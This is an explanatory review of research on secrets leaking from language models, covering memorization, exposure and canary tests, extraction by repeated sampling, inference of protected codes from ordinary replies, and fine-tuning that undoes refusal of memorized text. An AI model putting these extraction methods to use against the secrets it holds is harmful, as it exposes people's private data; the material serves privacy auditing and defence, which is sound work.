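# Why some kinds of confidential information leak more easily from language models than others

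## What it means for a language model to leak a secret, and how leaks are counted

In research on leaks from language models, a secret is any information that a model holds and should not pass to the person asking. A leak is an output from which someone not entitled to the secret can read or infer all or part of it, and extraction means getting a model to produce such an output. The leakage rate is the share of trials that produce a leak. For example, *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) measured leakage rates in GPT-OSS-120B of about 78% for email addresses and 0% for credit card numbers.

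### Where a model holds a secret

A secret can be stored in a model's weights or in its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If the training data contain a phone number, the model may become able to reproduce it later, which makes the number a memorized secret. The context is the text the model is currently processing, such as a developer's instructions, an uploaded document or an earlier message. A context secret appears there word for word and is gone once the context is cleared, while a memorized secret stays until someone changes the weights.

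Tests can easily confuse memorized information with information copied from the input. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, looked for memorized contact details in three open models whose training data include the Enron emails, a public archive of messages from a bankrupt American energy company. Each test conversation opened with a fragment of a real message, and the fragments contained addresses. In the main experiment, 29–53% of the genuine addresses and numbers in the models' replies were already in the input, so the models could have copied them. Khaderi and colleagues counted only the rest as memorized.

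### Tokens, perplexity and entropy

Language models write one token at a time. A token is often a word or part of a word. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a vocabulary in which "tokens" is a single token while "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization". To choose each token, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then selects one and appends it to the text.

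Byte-pair encoding, a common way to split text into tokens, starts from single characters and merges neighbouring pairs in the order of a fixed ranking until no listed pair remains. *OTRO* (2026) gives the example of "BPE" with a space before it, which ends as two tokens after the space merges with B and P merges with E. The ranking reflects which pairs are frequent in ordinary text, so a common first name may be one token, while a random key usually breaks into many short ones.

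Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of k tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities p₁ to pₖ in turn, it is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(−1/k).

Suppose a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for an even choice among four tokens at each step. A phrase the model can complete with near certainty has a perplexity close to 1.

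Entropy is a property of the process that generated the secret and does not depend on any model's predictions. It is the average unpredictability in bits, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a random decimal digit has log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A random four-digit code has 10,000 possible values and therefore about 13.3 bits. If people choose birth years as their codes, the entropy is lower even though the codes are the same length.

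Dividing a string into different tokens does not make it more or less random. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that total entropy is the same under any two tokenizations from which the original text can be recovered exactly. Tokenization may still affect what a model memorizes. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports that models with larger byte-pair vocabularies memorized more of their training text. The effect was strong for names, web addresses and uncommon phrases, which often became single tokens.

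A random key has high entropy wherever it is stored, but it may have very low perplexity for a model that has memorized it. Many tests of memorization look for this combination.

### Holding, retrieving and refusing

For a model to reproduce a secret on request, it must hold the secret, the request must retrieve it, and trained refusal must not stop the answer. The probability of such a leak is a product:

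P(leak) = P(held) × P(retrieved, if held) × P(not refused, if retrieved).

Two invented examples show why the factors matter separately. Suppose a model has memorized 5% of the phone numbers in its training data, a typical request retrieves 40% of those, and the model never refuses. The leakage rate is 2%. Now suppose a card number is in the current conversation, so the model certainly has it. Requests retrieve it 98% of the time and the model refuses 98% of the time, which again gives a rate of about 2%. Better refusal training would help with the phone numbers but do little for card numbers, and anything that weakened refusal would expose nearly all the card numbers.

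*Hubble* (2025) provides evidence on holding and retrieval from a set of open models trained on ordinary web text and invented biographies, each inserted a known number of times. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, an eight-billion-parameter model supplied a missing personal detail with close to 100% accuracy if the test gave it the most surrounding text. It did much worse when given only the person's name. The biographies and the weights were the same, so the difference was in retrieval. Holding also varied within a single biography, since the model could memorize one fact about a person and miss another.

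A model can refuse to reproduce text that it has memorized. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B could reproduce up to 92% of a book's words in matching passages. The version trained to follow instructions reproduced 10.5–24.5%, but further training on another author's novels raised this to 49.7–80.3%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, had already concluded from work on ChatGPT that alignment training does not eliminate memorization.

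A model can also leak a secret without stating it directly. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a numeric code to protect. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it, so a test that used only direct requests would have found no leaks. But a second model, trained on the first model's replies to harmless requests, could infer a four-digit code exactly in up to 82% of cases.

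### Structure, salience and plausibility

There are three possible explanations for why some types of secret leak more than others, and experiments can test each one.

A secret's structure is its length, format, randomness and division into tokens. If structure determines how easily a secret leaks, replacing the secret with one of a different structure should change the leakage rate even when the surrounding sentence stays the same.

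Salience is how much the surrounding text makes the secret stand out, through a label, a warning, repetition or position. An experiment on salience keeps the secret string the same and changes the text around it, and the leak rate should change as a result.

A secret's plausibility is the probability the model would assign to its text without having been given it. To test how plausibility affects leaks, a researcher can measure each secret's perplexity on a model that has never been exposed to it. Among secrets of the same form and in the same surroundings, those with lower perplexity should leak more.

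These predictions conflict in places, partly because a single property can act in opposite directions at different steps. A random key is very hard to guess, so plausibility predicts few leaks, but it is also easy to recognize. *PRISM* (2026), a system for catching secrets as a model writes them, checks for runs of eight or more digits, the patterns of email addresses and other identifiers, and strings that look like credentials. A model trained to refuse could rely on similar cues, so a low leakage rate for keys would fit both explanations. Putting the key in the context could separate them, because the model would not need to guess it. If the rate stayed low, refusal would be the likelier cause.

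Making a secret more salient also has mixed effects. A model is more likely to retain a secret that is repeated in its training data. A warning in the context should make the model more likely to refuse to reveal a secret, but Fairoze and colleagues found that the most emphatic secrecy instructions made codes easier to infer from Claude Opus 4.6's ordinary output, apparently because the model avoided the protected number so consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly under every wording they tried.

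The gap between the email and card figures also has more than one possible explanation. Guessing had little to do with it, because both kinds of secret were in the conversation. Maldonado Romero suggests that the models respond to format and to signs of sensitivity. That is plausible, but a card number differs from an email address in its digits, its name and how seriously people take its loss, and the experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which ones mattered.

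### Why leakage rates are hard to compare

Two studies can report very different rates for the same behaviour because they count different things. *PrivDrift* ended each of its 1,000 conversations with three alternative questions, asked separately. GPT-OSS-120B leaked in 37.57% of its replies, and in 47.70% of conversations if a leak in any of the three replies counts. Khaderi and colleagues mainly count new genuine contact details per ten-turn conversation, and do not report a percentage of this sort. Their count for GPT-J-6B was about 0.9 when it had no search system attached and kept the full conversation in view.

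The rule for what counts as a match matters more for some secrets than for others. Maldonado Romero first compared strings, ignoring formatting, then had a second language model judge whether the remaining replies revealed the secret in another form. This second step added at most 1.1 percentage points to any model's per-conversation leak rate. But for longer text, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that string comparison would have missed at least nine-tenths of the training examples they recovered, because a maths problem with altered answer options is still recognizably the same problem. Exact matching therefore suits card numbers, which are useless to a thief if the digits are altered, but it undercounts leaks of business plans or medical histories.

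#### Repeated tries

Whether a test detects a leak can depend on the number of tries. Many tests of memorization give the model the beginning of a training passage, take the single most probable token at each step, and check whether the true continuation appears. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that such tests can miss memorized passages. In one of its examples, the correct token ranked second at a single position, and the output diverged from the passage from there. When the model instead chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, it produced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, so someone repeating the request would need about six tries on average.

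If the chance of a leak on each try is p, the chance of no leak is 1 − p. The chance of no leak in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a probability p = 0.01 of producing a secret on each try, the chance that it does so at least once in n = 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes 299 tries. Researchers can calculate p without running all these tries by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens of the secret.

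The choice of measure greatly affects published rates. On 10,000 Enron examples, the single-try test extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, while the maximum over many tries was 9.04%. The choice could also reverse a ranking. Pythia 1B looked leakier than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B in the single-try test, but less leaky whenever Hayes and colleagues accounted for repeated sampling.

The formula works only when the tries are independent and have the same p, so it can't be applied to a rate averaged over many secrets. If 1% of secrets leak on every try and the other 99% never leak, the average rate is 1% per try, but only 1% of the secrets will have leaked after 100 tries. *PrivDrift* found a similar pattern. Three independent questions, each with a 37.57% chance of causing a leak, would have produced a leak in about 76% of conversations. The actual figure was 47.70%, which means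 that leaks were concentrated in some conversations and rare in others, as one would expect when the type of secret matters so much.

#### Recall and lucky guesses

A model can give a correct answer by guessing, without remembering the secret. A random guess is right half the time for a yes-or-no diagnosis, but only once in 10,000 tries for a random four-digit code. One measure that accounts for this is exposure, which scores how highly a model ranks a planted secret among all possible values of the same form.

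Email addresses are hard to classify as leaks because many can be guessed from a person's name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each address or phone number was already in the prompt. Almost all successful recoveries came from prompts that overlapped heavily with the target. For example, some prompts contained a fax number that differed from the target by only a digit or two. Without these high-overlap prompts, recovery fell to near zero.

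Khaderi and colleagues reached a less reassuring result for the Enron data. They calculated that a guesser who had the first six digits of a phone number right and drew the last four at random would hit a genuine number 4.1–6.9% of the time, depending on the model. Of the new phone numbers that the models produced, 20.8–40.7% were genuine. For Enron email addresses, guesses built from nearby names were right 2.5–3.8% of the time, and the models' own addresses were right 37.2–43.3% of the time. Guessing cannot explain gaps that large, but it could still account for some apparent leaks. With a search system attached and the full conversation in view, 42–54% of the addresses they had counted as leaks could have been put together from words in the input or the reply. The two studies used different models and training data, and together they suggest that models do recall some contact details and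 that a test without a guessing baseline will overstate how many.

#### What a failed extraction shows

If a test extracts a secret more often than chance would, the model held that secret. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not hold the secret, the request may not have retrieved it, or the model may have refused to reveal it. Extraction tests therefore give only a lower bound on the secrets a model has memorized, a limitation that *Hubble* states for its own tests. When a secret is in the model's context, the model certainly has it, but a failed test leaves open whether a different request would have revealed it.

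More, Ganesh and Farnadi, in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, raised the bound by combining the results of different prompts and different versions of a model. This doubled the amount of training text they could extract. Some passages appeared only with a shorter prompt, a smaller model or an earlier version, so even the best single test would have missed them. They do not expect the total to rise without limit, and cite earlier work in which even optimized prompts could not extract knowledge that a model lacked.

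## Number codes planted in training data

A failed extraction test is easier to interpret when the researcher knows what was in the training data. To be sure of this, the researcher can plant an invented secret, called a canary, in the data and then look for it in the finished model. If the researcher chooses the canary at random, nobody can work it out from general knowledge, so a model that gives it a clearly higher probability than other values must have learned it in training.

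Carlini, Liu and colleagues developed this method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They first added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, on this text. The model had about 600,000 parameters. It completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits. Overtraining can't explain the result, because the model was too small to store all its training text and they stopped training before its predictions on new text began to get worse.

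### Exposure

A completion test gives only a yes or a no, and a model may have memorized a secret partly. Perplexity alone is a poor guide to this, because a line from a nursery rhyme will have a lower perplexity than a string of random words even if only the random words were in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared each canary with other values that they could have planted in its place. Their measure, exposure, uses the canary's rank when all the candidates are sorted by perplexity, with the lowest first. If there are N candidates and the canary has rank r,

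exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂ 10,000, or 13.29 bits, which is the maximum. At rank 100 it is 6.64 bits, and at rank 5,000 it is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone would need when working down the model's list.

A code that the model has not memorized is equally likely to have any rank, so its median exposure is 1 bit. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates the average as 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. The average is higher than the median because a few ranks near the top have very high scores, while no rank scores below zero. About one unmemorized code in 64 will score 6 bits or more by chance, so a single high score is weak evidence of memorization, and most of the results below are medians over many canaries. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in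 *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, still use the 1.44 baseline. They found exposure near that level in models trained with strong differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record.

Even a canary that ranks first may not appear in the model's ordinary output. In one of Carlini and colleagues' examples, the planted nine-digit number, scored as a whole, was the most likely of all billion candidates. A single-try test would still have missed it, because the most likely first digit was 0 and the number began with 2. To recover such numbers, they used a search guided by the model's token probabilities and tested it on canaries with about 2³⁰ possible values. The search always succeeded when exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

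Those figures are higher than the maximum of about 30 bits because they are estimates. Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the perplexities of a sample and used it to estimate the chance that a random candidate would have a lower perplexity than the canary. At an estimated exposure of E, that chance is 2^(−E), so the expected number of candidates ranked above the canary, out of 2³⁰, is 2^(30−E). This number is 0.5 at 31 bits and 0.125 at 33, which fits the sudden change from failure to success.

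The exposure needed to extract a random secret rises with its length, because a model has to retain more information about a longer one. When Carlini and colleagues trained models on individual employees' Enron emails, their search recovered a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32 but failed on a credit card number with 36. The two card numbers it did recover scored 48 and 52. True exposure can be at most about 30 bits for a nine-digit number and about 53 for a sixteen-digit one.

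### Visible, encoded and redacted codes

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, kept the secrets the same and changed what the model could see while learning them. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model that already works and trains it further on example inputs and replies. The loss, which training tries to reduce, covers only the reply. For an input x and a reply with tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

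loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The input affects every prediction, but the model gets no direct training in predicting the input itself.

In the simplest experiments, the models learned to turn rough email drafts into polished ones. Each canary was an email from a fictitious sender with a random four-digit code, and the code always appeared in the signature of the reply. The input had one of three forms:

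- Visible: the input contained the code in ordinary digits.
- Encoded: the input contained a disguised version. In binary, 2893 became 00101101001101. In a "chained fruit" code, which adds each digit to the one before it and replaces the result with the name of a fruit, 2893 became "cherry apple kiwi cherry".
- Redacted: the input had "[redacted]" where the code would have been.

After training, the researchers removed the code from the input and measured its exposure relative to all 10,000 possible codes. They also checked whether the model would produce the code when it chose the most likely token at each step. In other tests, they left the code in the input or replaced it with a different one, to see whether the model was copying from the input or recalling its training data.

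In runs where every canary appeared 64 times, Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, at four sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, recovered all 64 codes after redacted training but none after visible training. Exposure after visible training stayed near chance.

### Why a model barely memorizes a code it can copy

Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions are poor. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so a model that is already nearly certain of that token gets almost no signal.

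When the code is visible in the input, the model can predict it with close to certainty from the start. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two of the Qwen3 models before fine-tuning, and both copied all 256 test codes from the input into the reply. If such a model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.999, the training signal is proportional to 0.001 and mostly strengthens copying, which already works. The model can predict the code without connecting it with the sender's name or the wording of the email.

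When the code is redacted, the model has nothing to copy, and because the code is random, the model can't work it out from the rest of the email. Before it has learned anything about the code, it can do no better than give each digit a probability of about 0.1, so the signal is proportional to 0.9, which is 900 times stronger than when the model can copy the code. Training can reduce the loss on that example only by changing the weights so that the sender and the surrounding text lead to those four digits, which amounts to memorizing the code.

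The substitution test supports this account. After training with visible codes, Qwen3-1.7B always reproduced whichever code was in the input, even if training had paired that email with a different code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found a similar effect with behaviour. If the training prompts already call for a trait, such as answering in Spanish, the model is under less pressure to adopt it generally. Schwarzschild and colleagues also predict, but did not test, that a model with random initial weights might memorize even visible codes, because it would not yet have learned to copy.

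The difference depended on how well the model could predict the code from the rest of the example when it was trained on that example. If salience explained the difference, visible codes would have leaked more, because a visible code appears twice in every example, in the input and in the reply, while a redacted code appears only once. Structure and plausibility can't explain it either, because the codes were the same random digits in both conditions.

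#### Codes in disguise

Encoded codes usually fell between the two extremes. At 16 or more appearances, binary and chained-fruit training gave median exposures above those for visible codes and below those for redacted ones. However, no model recovered a complete code once the encoded version was gone, even when every canary appeared 64 times.

The codes were still in the weights. When the prompt included the encoded version, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B produced all 64 of the codes they had been trained on. When the researchers encoded 256 new codes in binary, neither model got any right, and with chained fruit they got only four and five. The models could often work out the first digit of a new code but rarely the whole number. They seem to have memorized many of the pairings between encoded version and code without fully learning the rule. In such a case, a model reveals the secret only when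 the request includes the encoded version, so a test that leaves it out will make the model look safer than it is.

Harder disguises generally led to more memorization. In an experiment with codes in screenshots, Schwarzschild and colleagues gave a model the rule for converting the displayed code into the one it had to type. After four appearances, reversing the characters gave median exposures of 1.2–1.9 bits, close to simple copying. Moving each letter and digit four places forward gave 3.05 bits, and combining that shift with a reversal of all eight characters gave 8.76. Redaction gave 14.29, the maximum in that test. The pattern fits the explanation above, since a model starts with a lower probability for the right answer when the conversion is difficult. But the experiment did not measure difficulty separately, so some other property of the disguises could be responsible.

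### Tests on useful tasks and on screenshots

Current models can already rewrite emails, so people have little reason to fine-tune them for it. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where fine-tuning clearly helped. One was Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' questions by topic. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model tested in *PrivDrift*, from 56.1% to 93.1%. Another was TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text, on which Qwen3-14B improved from 21.8% to 70.4%. In both tasks, the canary was a four-digit reference number that the model had to add to its answer.

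They also tested four vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The useful task was to find buttons and other items in screenshots. In the canary examples, the model had to type a reference code made up of a three-letter prefix and eight random letters and digits. The screenshot either showed the code or had a blank patch over it.

The table gives median exposure with the code hidden at the time of testing.

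| Task and model | Maximum exposure | After training with visible codes | After training with redacted codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, GPT-OSS-20B | 13.29 | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 13.29 after 16 appearances |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-14B | 13.29 | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 after 32 appearances |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.29 | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 after 4 appearances |

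After 128 appearances of visible codes, all four vision-language models copied every code they could see and recovered none that the researchers had covered up. When the screen showed a different code, they typed that code in 65–93% of cases and never typed the one from training.

For screenshots, the maximum means only that the true code ranked first among 20,000 codes. There are 2⁴³ possible codes, too many to rank, so the researchers compared each true code with 19,999 others, and some of the untested codes could still rank higher. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, ranked the true code first in 199 of 216 cases after 16 appearances but wrote it out correctly in only 73. After 32 appearances this difference nearly disappeared, and the four models reproduced 96–100% of the codes exactly.

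### Repetition, timing and other canaries

Among redacted codes, more repetition generally led to more memorization. On Banking77, median exposure was 3.95 bits after four appearances, 8.90 after eight and 13.29 after sixteen. The number of appearances needed to reach maximum exposure ranged from four to 32 across the three models in the table, so these experiments do not suggest a generally safe number of repetitions.

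#### Early and late appearances

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied when the same canaries appeared in training. Each code appeared eight times in Qwen3-1.7B's training on emails. Median exposure was 3.26 when all eight appearances were in the first fifth of training and 6.80 when they were in the last fifth. One likely reason is that later training on other examples partly overwrites what the model learned earlier.

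That experiment used a constant learning rate, the setting that controls how much each example changes the weights. Many developers instead reduce the rate towards zero as training goes on, often along a cosine curve. On Banking77 this reversed the result:

| Position of the eight appearances | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
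| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

Codes that appear when the learning rate is close to zero barely change the weights. The Banking77 runs also differed in their peak learning rates, so they do not isolate the effect of the schedule. The screenshot experiments are stronger evidence, because they used the same peak rate for both schedules and showed the same reversal in all four models. When the researchers tested every group about 20 updates after its last appearance, exposure under cosine decay was still lower for late codes, so a longer time to forget was not the main cause.

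#### The company of other secrets

How often the other canaries appeared could matter as much as timing. On TAT-QA, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 1.07 when all the others also appeared four times, and 13.29 when some of the others appeared 16, 64 or 256 times. On Banking77, the same change raised their median exposure from 3.95 to 13.29.

These comparisons increased both the number of times each canary was repeated and the share of the training data made up of canaries. On TAT-QA, the total rose from 128 canary examples to 2,720. A more careful experiment with Qwen3-4B kept the total the same and moved a second group of 64 canaries from just after the main group to just before it. Moving the second group raised the exposure of 86% of the codes in the main group, typically by 4.77 bits.

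One possible explanation is that earlier canaries train the model to predict a code in the signature and to base it on the sender's details, which would make later codes easier to learn. If seeing the format were enough, many different codes shown once each should have the same effect as a few codes shown repeatedly. In a single run with 512 other codes shown once each, the main group's median exposure was 1.16, compared with 1.91 with no other canaries and 7.21 when 64 codes appeared eight times each. Repeating the other codes therefore seems to matter, but one run can't establish why.

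Real personal data can show a similar effect. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that including more email addresses in training data made addresses already there easier to extract. Some addresses they could not extract from one version of a model became extractable after further training on similar addresses. Removing some people's addresses and retraining could also expose other people's.

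### The same secret can look safe or exposed

A four-digit code in a fine-tuning set can thus have an exposure near 1 or near 13, depending on the input beside it, the learning rate when it appears and the other secrets in the data. For example, a company might train a support assistant on past conversations. If customers type their order numbers and the replies repeat them, the model can copy the numbers from the input, so training does little to make it memorize them. If staff looked up account numbers in a database and added them to their replies, the model could learn to produce them only by memorizing them. A canary test that used only codes that also appear in the input would not detect the risk of the model leaking account numbers.

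The opposite mistake is to leave the code in the test input and count it as memorized when the model copies it. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the code visible, hidden and replaced. They also warn that low exposure for visible codes does not guarantee privacy.

Some secrets appear only in the input of a training example and never in the reply. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on German hospital records to write follow-up plans that did not contain the patients' names. They gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, but both totals came from only 15 different names. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. These results are weak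 evidence that fine-tuning makes a model reveal the names of more people, although other measures in the study showed increases for some models.

Szep and colleagues also found that repetition poorly predicted which names leaked. How often a name appeared in the training records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Llama 3.2 1B produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers used a learning rate about ten times higher. The researchers suggest that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition, which would fit the results with planted codes.

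### What fine-tuning cannot show about pretraining

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, differs from these experiments in ways that affect memorization. The loss normally includes every token, so when a phone number first appears in a document, the model has to predict it without having seen it there, much as with a redacted code. The model can copy the number only when it appears again in the same document. The low exposure of visible codes in fine-tuning is therefore no reason to think that a secret in pretraining data is safe. The model also begins pretraining with random weights and may not be able to copy at all in the early stages.

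The amount of other training data also differs greatly. Sixteen appearances of each of 64 codes made up about a tenth of the Banking77 training set. Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, learned from more than a billion word sequences. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries made of random words in that data. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, too low for their search to recover it, and very rare ones showed no sign of memorization. Smart Compose used an older kind of network, so the figures don't carry over directly to current models, but they show that a count of repetitions can mislead without the size of the dataset. *Hubble*, which controlled repetition in pretraining, recommends diluting sensitive data with other text and paying attention to the order in which it appears.

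Random codes also differ from most real secrets because they have a fixed form and are unrelated to anything else the model has learned, whereas a diagnosis or a home town may be partly predictable. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider their codes reasonable substitutes for social security numbers but say that facts about a person may behave differently. Choosing between odd and ordinary text for a canary raises a similar problem.

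Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, and the pretraining data can affect how easily the fine-tuning data leaks. Marek and colleagues tested how well an attacker could tell whether a particular record had been in the fine-tuning data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a moderate level of differential privacy, their strongest attack averaged 0.78 when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining text and 0.73 when it did not. The difference is modest, but it means that the results of a fine-tuning test on one base model may not hold for another with different pretraining. In the same experiments, most fine-tuning methods left the model's memorization of pretraining text largely intact. A model could therefore pass every test for codes planted in fine-tuning and still reproduce secrets from its pretraining data, so Marek and colleagues call for testing each stage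 separately and both together.

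## Unusual and ordinary planted text

Schwarzschild and colleagues planted codes that were all equally random, so their experiments could not test whether plausible text leaks more. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting passages that ranged from ordinary film reviews to near-random text. Attackers with access to the model could detect surprising passages more easily, while attackers who had only text written by the model could generally detect ordinary passages more easily.

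These experiments used membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record's full text, so a successful attack doesn't reveal any more of it. But learning that the record was in the training data can still expose private information, such as a person's diagnosis if everyone in the dataset has the same disease.

### Two kinds of access

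Some organizations fine-tune a model on private records and publish synthetic records from the model instead of the originals. Meeus and colleagues imitated this with Mistral-7B, an open model, and two public datasets, SST-2 (43,296 film review excerpts) and AG News (120,000 news articles). They made 1,000 canaries and planted each one with a probability of one half, leaving about 500 as controls. The fine-tuned model then wrote as many synthetic records as there were real ones.

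An attacker with access to the model can see what probability it gives to a canary. Common phrases have a high probability in any model, so the researchers divided this figure by the average for four comparison models, two of which had trained on the canary:

score = P(canary, target model) / average P(canary, comparison models).

With only the synthetic text, their best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words. It estimated the probability that word w follows word v as

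P(w | v) = (count of "v w" + 1) / (count of "v" + V),

where V is the number of different words in the text. Multiplying these probabilities along the canary gives a probability for the whole passage, which the attack again compared with the results from the comparison models. If training on a canary had influenced the model's writing, the canary's word pairs should be slightly more common than expected.

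The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen planted canary scored higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Each planted canary appeared 12 times, and the surprising ones had a perplexity of about 250.

| Dataset | Type of canary | Access to the model | Synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary | 0.911 | 0.741 |
| SST-2 | Surprising | 0.999 | 0.620 |
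| AG News | Ordinary | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| AG News | Surprising | 0.996 | 0.654 |

The difference on SST-2 is larger if the attacker can tolerate few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an attacker with access to the model detected 97.2% of the surprising canaries and 14.8% of the ordinary ones. However, the ordinary SST-2 canaries had 30 words and all the others had 50, which may account for part of the gap. On AG News, where the lengths were equal, the figures were 95.5% and 94.1%.

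An experiment that varied only the canaries' perplexity provides better evidence. As perplexity rose, canaries became steadily easier to detect through the model. Detection through synthetic text improved at first, then fell until it was barely better than guessing at a perplexity of about 100,000, where the canaries were close to random tokens. Canaries also had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable through synthetic text as through the model.

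### Why a memorized canary may not appear in the output

Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, so a model trained on a surprising passage gives that passage a much higher probability than models that never saw it. An ordinary review is already largely predictable, so training on it raises its probability less.

When the model writes, however, it has to begin the canary before it can continue it. Suppose a model would complete a canary after the first five words, but each of those words has only a 1 in 100 chance of coming next. The chance of writing all five is 1 in 10 billion, so 43,296 synthetic records would almost certainly not include the canary. If the canary instead began with a phrase that opens one record in 1,000, about 43 records would start with that phrase and could continue with the memorized part. Meeus and colleagues' sampling method made unlikely openings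 even rarer, because at each step it excluded the least probable tokens, which together made up about 5% of the total probability.

They therefore designed a hybrid canary with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending. They took the opening words of a real record and had the original Mistral model continue them in an erratic style. They adjusted the endings to keep the perplexity of each whole canary at about 31, and included each one 16 times. The scores below are for attacks that used only synthetic text.

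| Ordinary words at the start | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| 20 | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 30 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Entire canary | 0.741 | 0.676 |

A hybrid had the highest score on both datasets, but only by a modest margin, and the hybrid with the ten-word opening scored lowest on AG News. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, no hybrid did best. The attack found 10.1% of the fully ordinary canaries on SST-2 and 8.9% of the canaries with no ordinary opening on AG News, but at most 6.9% of any type of hybrid. These results give the explanation some support but do not settle it. If the explanation is right, it matters for real secrets, because many of them also put something unusual after ordinary text, such as an account number at the end of a routine sentence.

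### Canaries made by high-temperature sampling

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, used a language model to write the canaries at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. At temperature T, the probability of a token with raw score z is proportional to exp(z/T). Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1 would have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2.

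The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B for emails of the kind an American energy company might have sent around 2000. At temperature 0.8, it wrote believable office messages, including one about a delayed propane delivery. At temperature 2, the sample email began normally and then became incoherent, and at temperature 3 it was mostly fragments in several alphabets. They then fine-tuned Gemma on the Enron emails with 3,000 canaries of one type planted among them, and kept another 3,000 as controls.

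Detection is measured by μ, which is roughly the distance in standard deviations between the scores of planted and control canaries. A μ of zero means no separation, and 1.35 corresponds to finding 75% of planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of controls.

High-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect for someone with access to the model. Canaries made of completely random tokens are even more surprising, but they were harder to detect unless each one appeared 30 times. Meeus and colleagues had found that detection kept improving as canaries became more surprising, up to near-random text, so the point where more surprise stops helping probably depends on the training setup.

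#### Why these canaries are easy to memorize

The main experiments used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. With so few weights to train, the model most easily learns text that is close to what it could already write. Canaries sampled from the model itself are closer to such text than random tokens are, because even at T = 3 each token depends partly on those before it.

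Tests on the smaller Gemma 3 1B support this explanation. The best temperature for detection rose with rank, from 0.8–1 at rank 4 to 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. When the researchers trained all the weights, detection reached the top of the scale even for random tokens. Canaries generated by the 1B version also worked on the 12B version, possibly because the two models share training data and a tokenizer.

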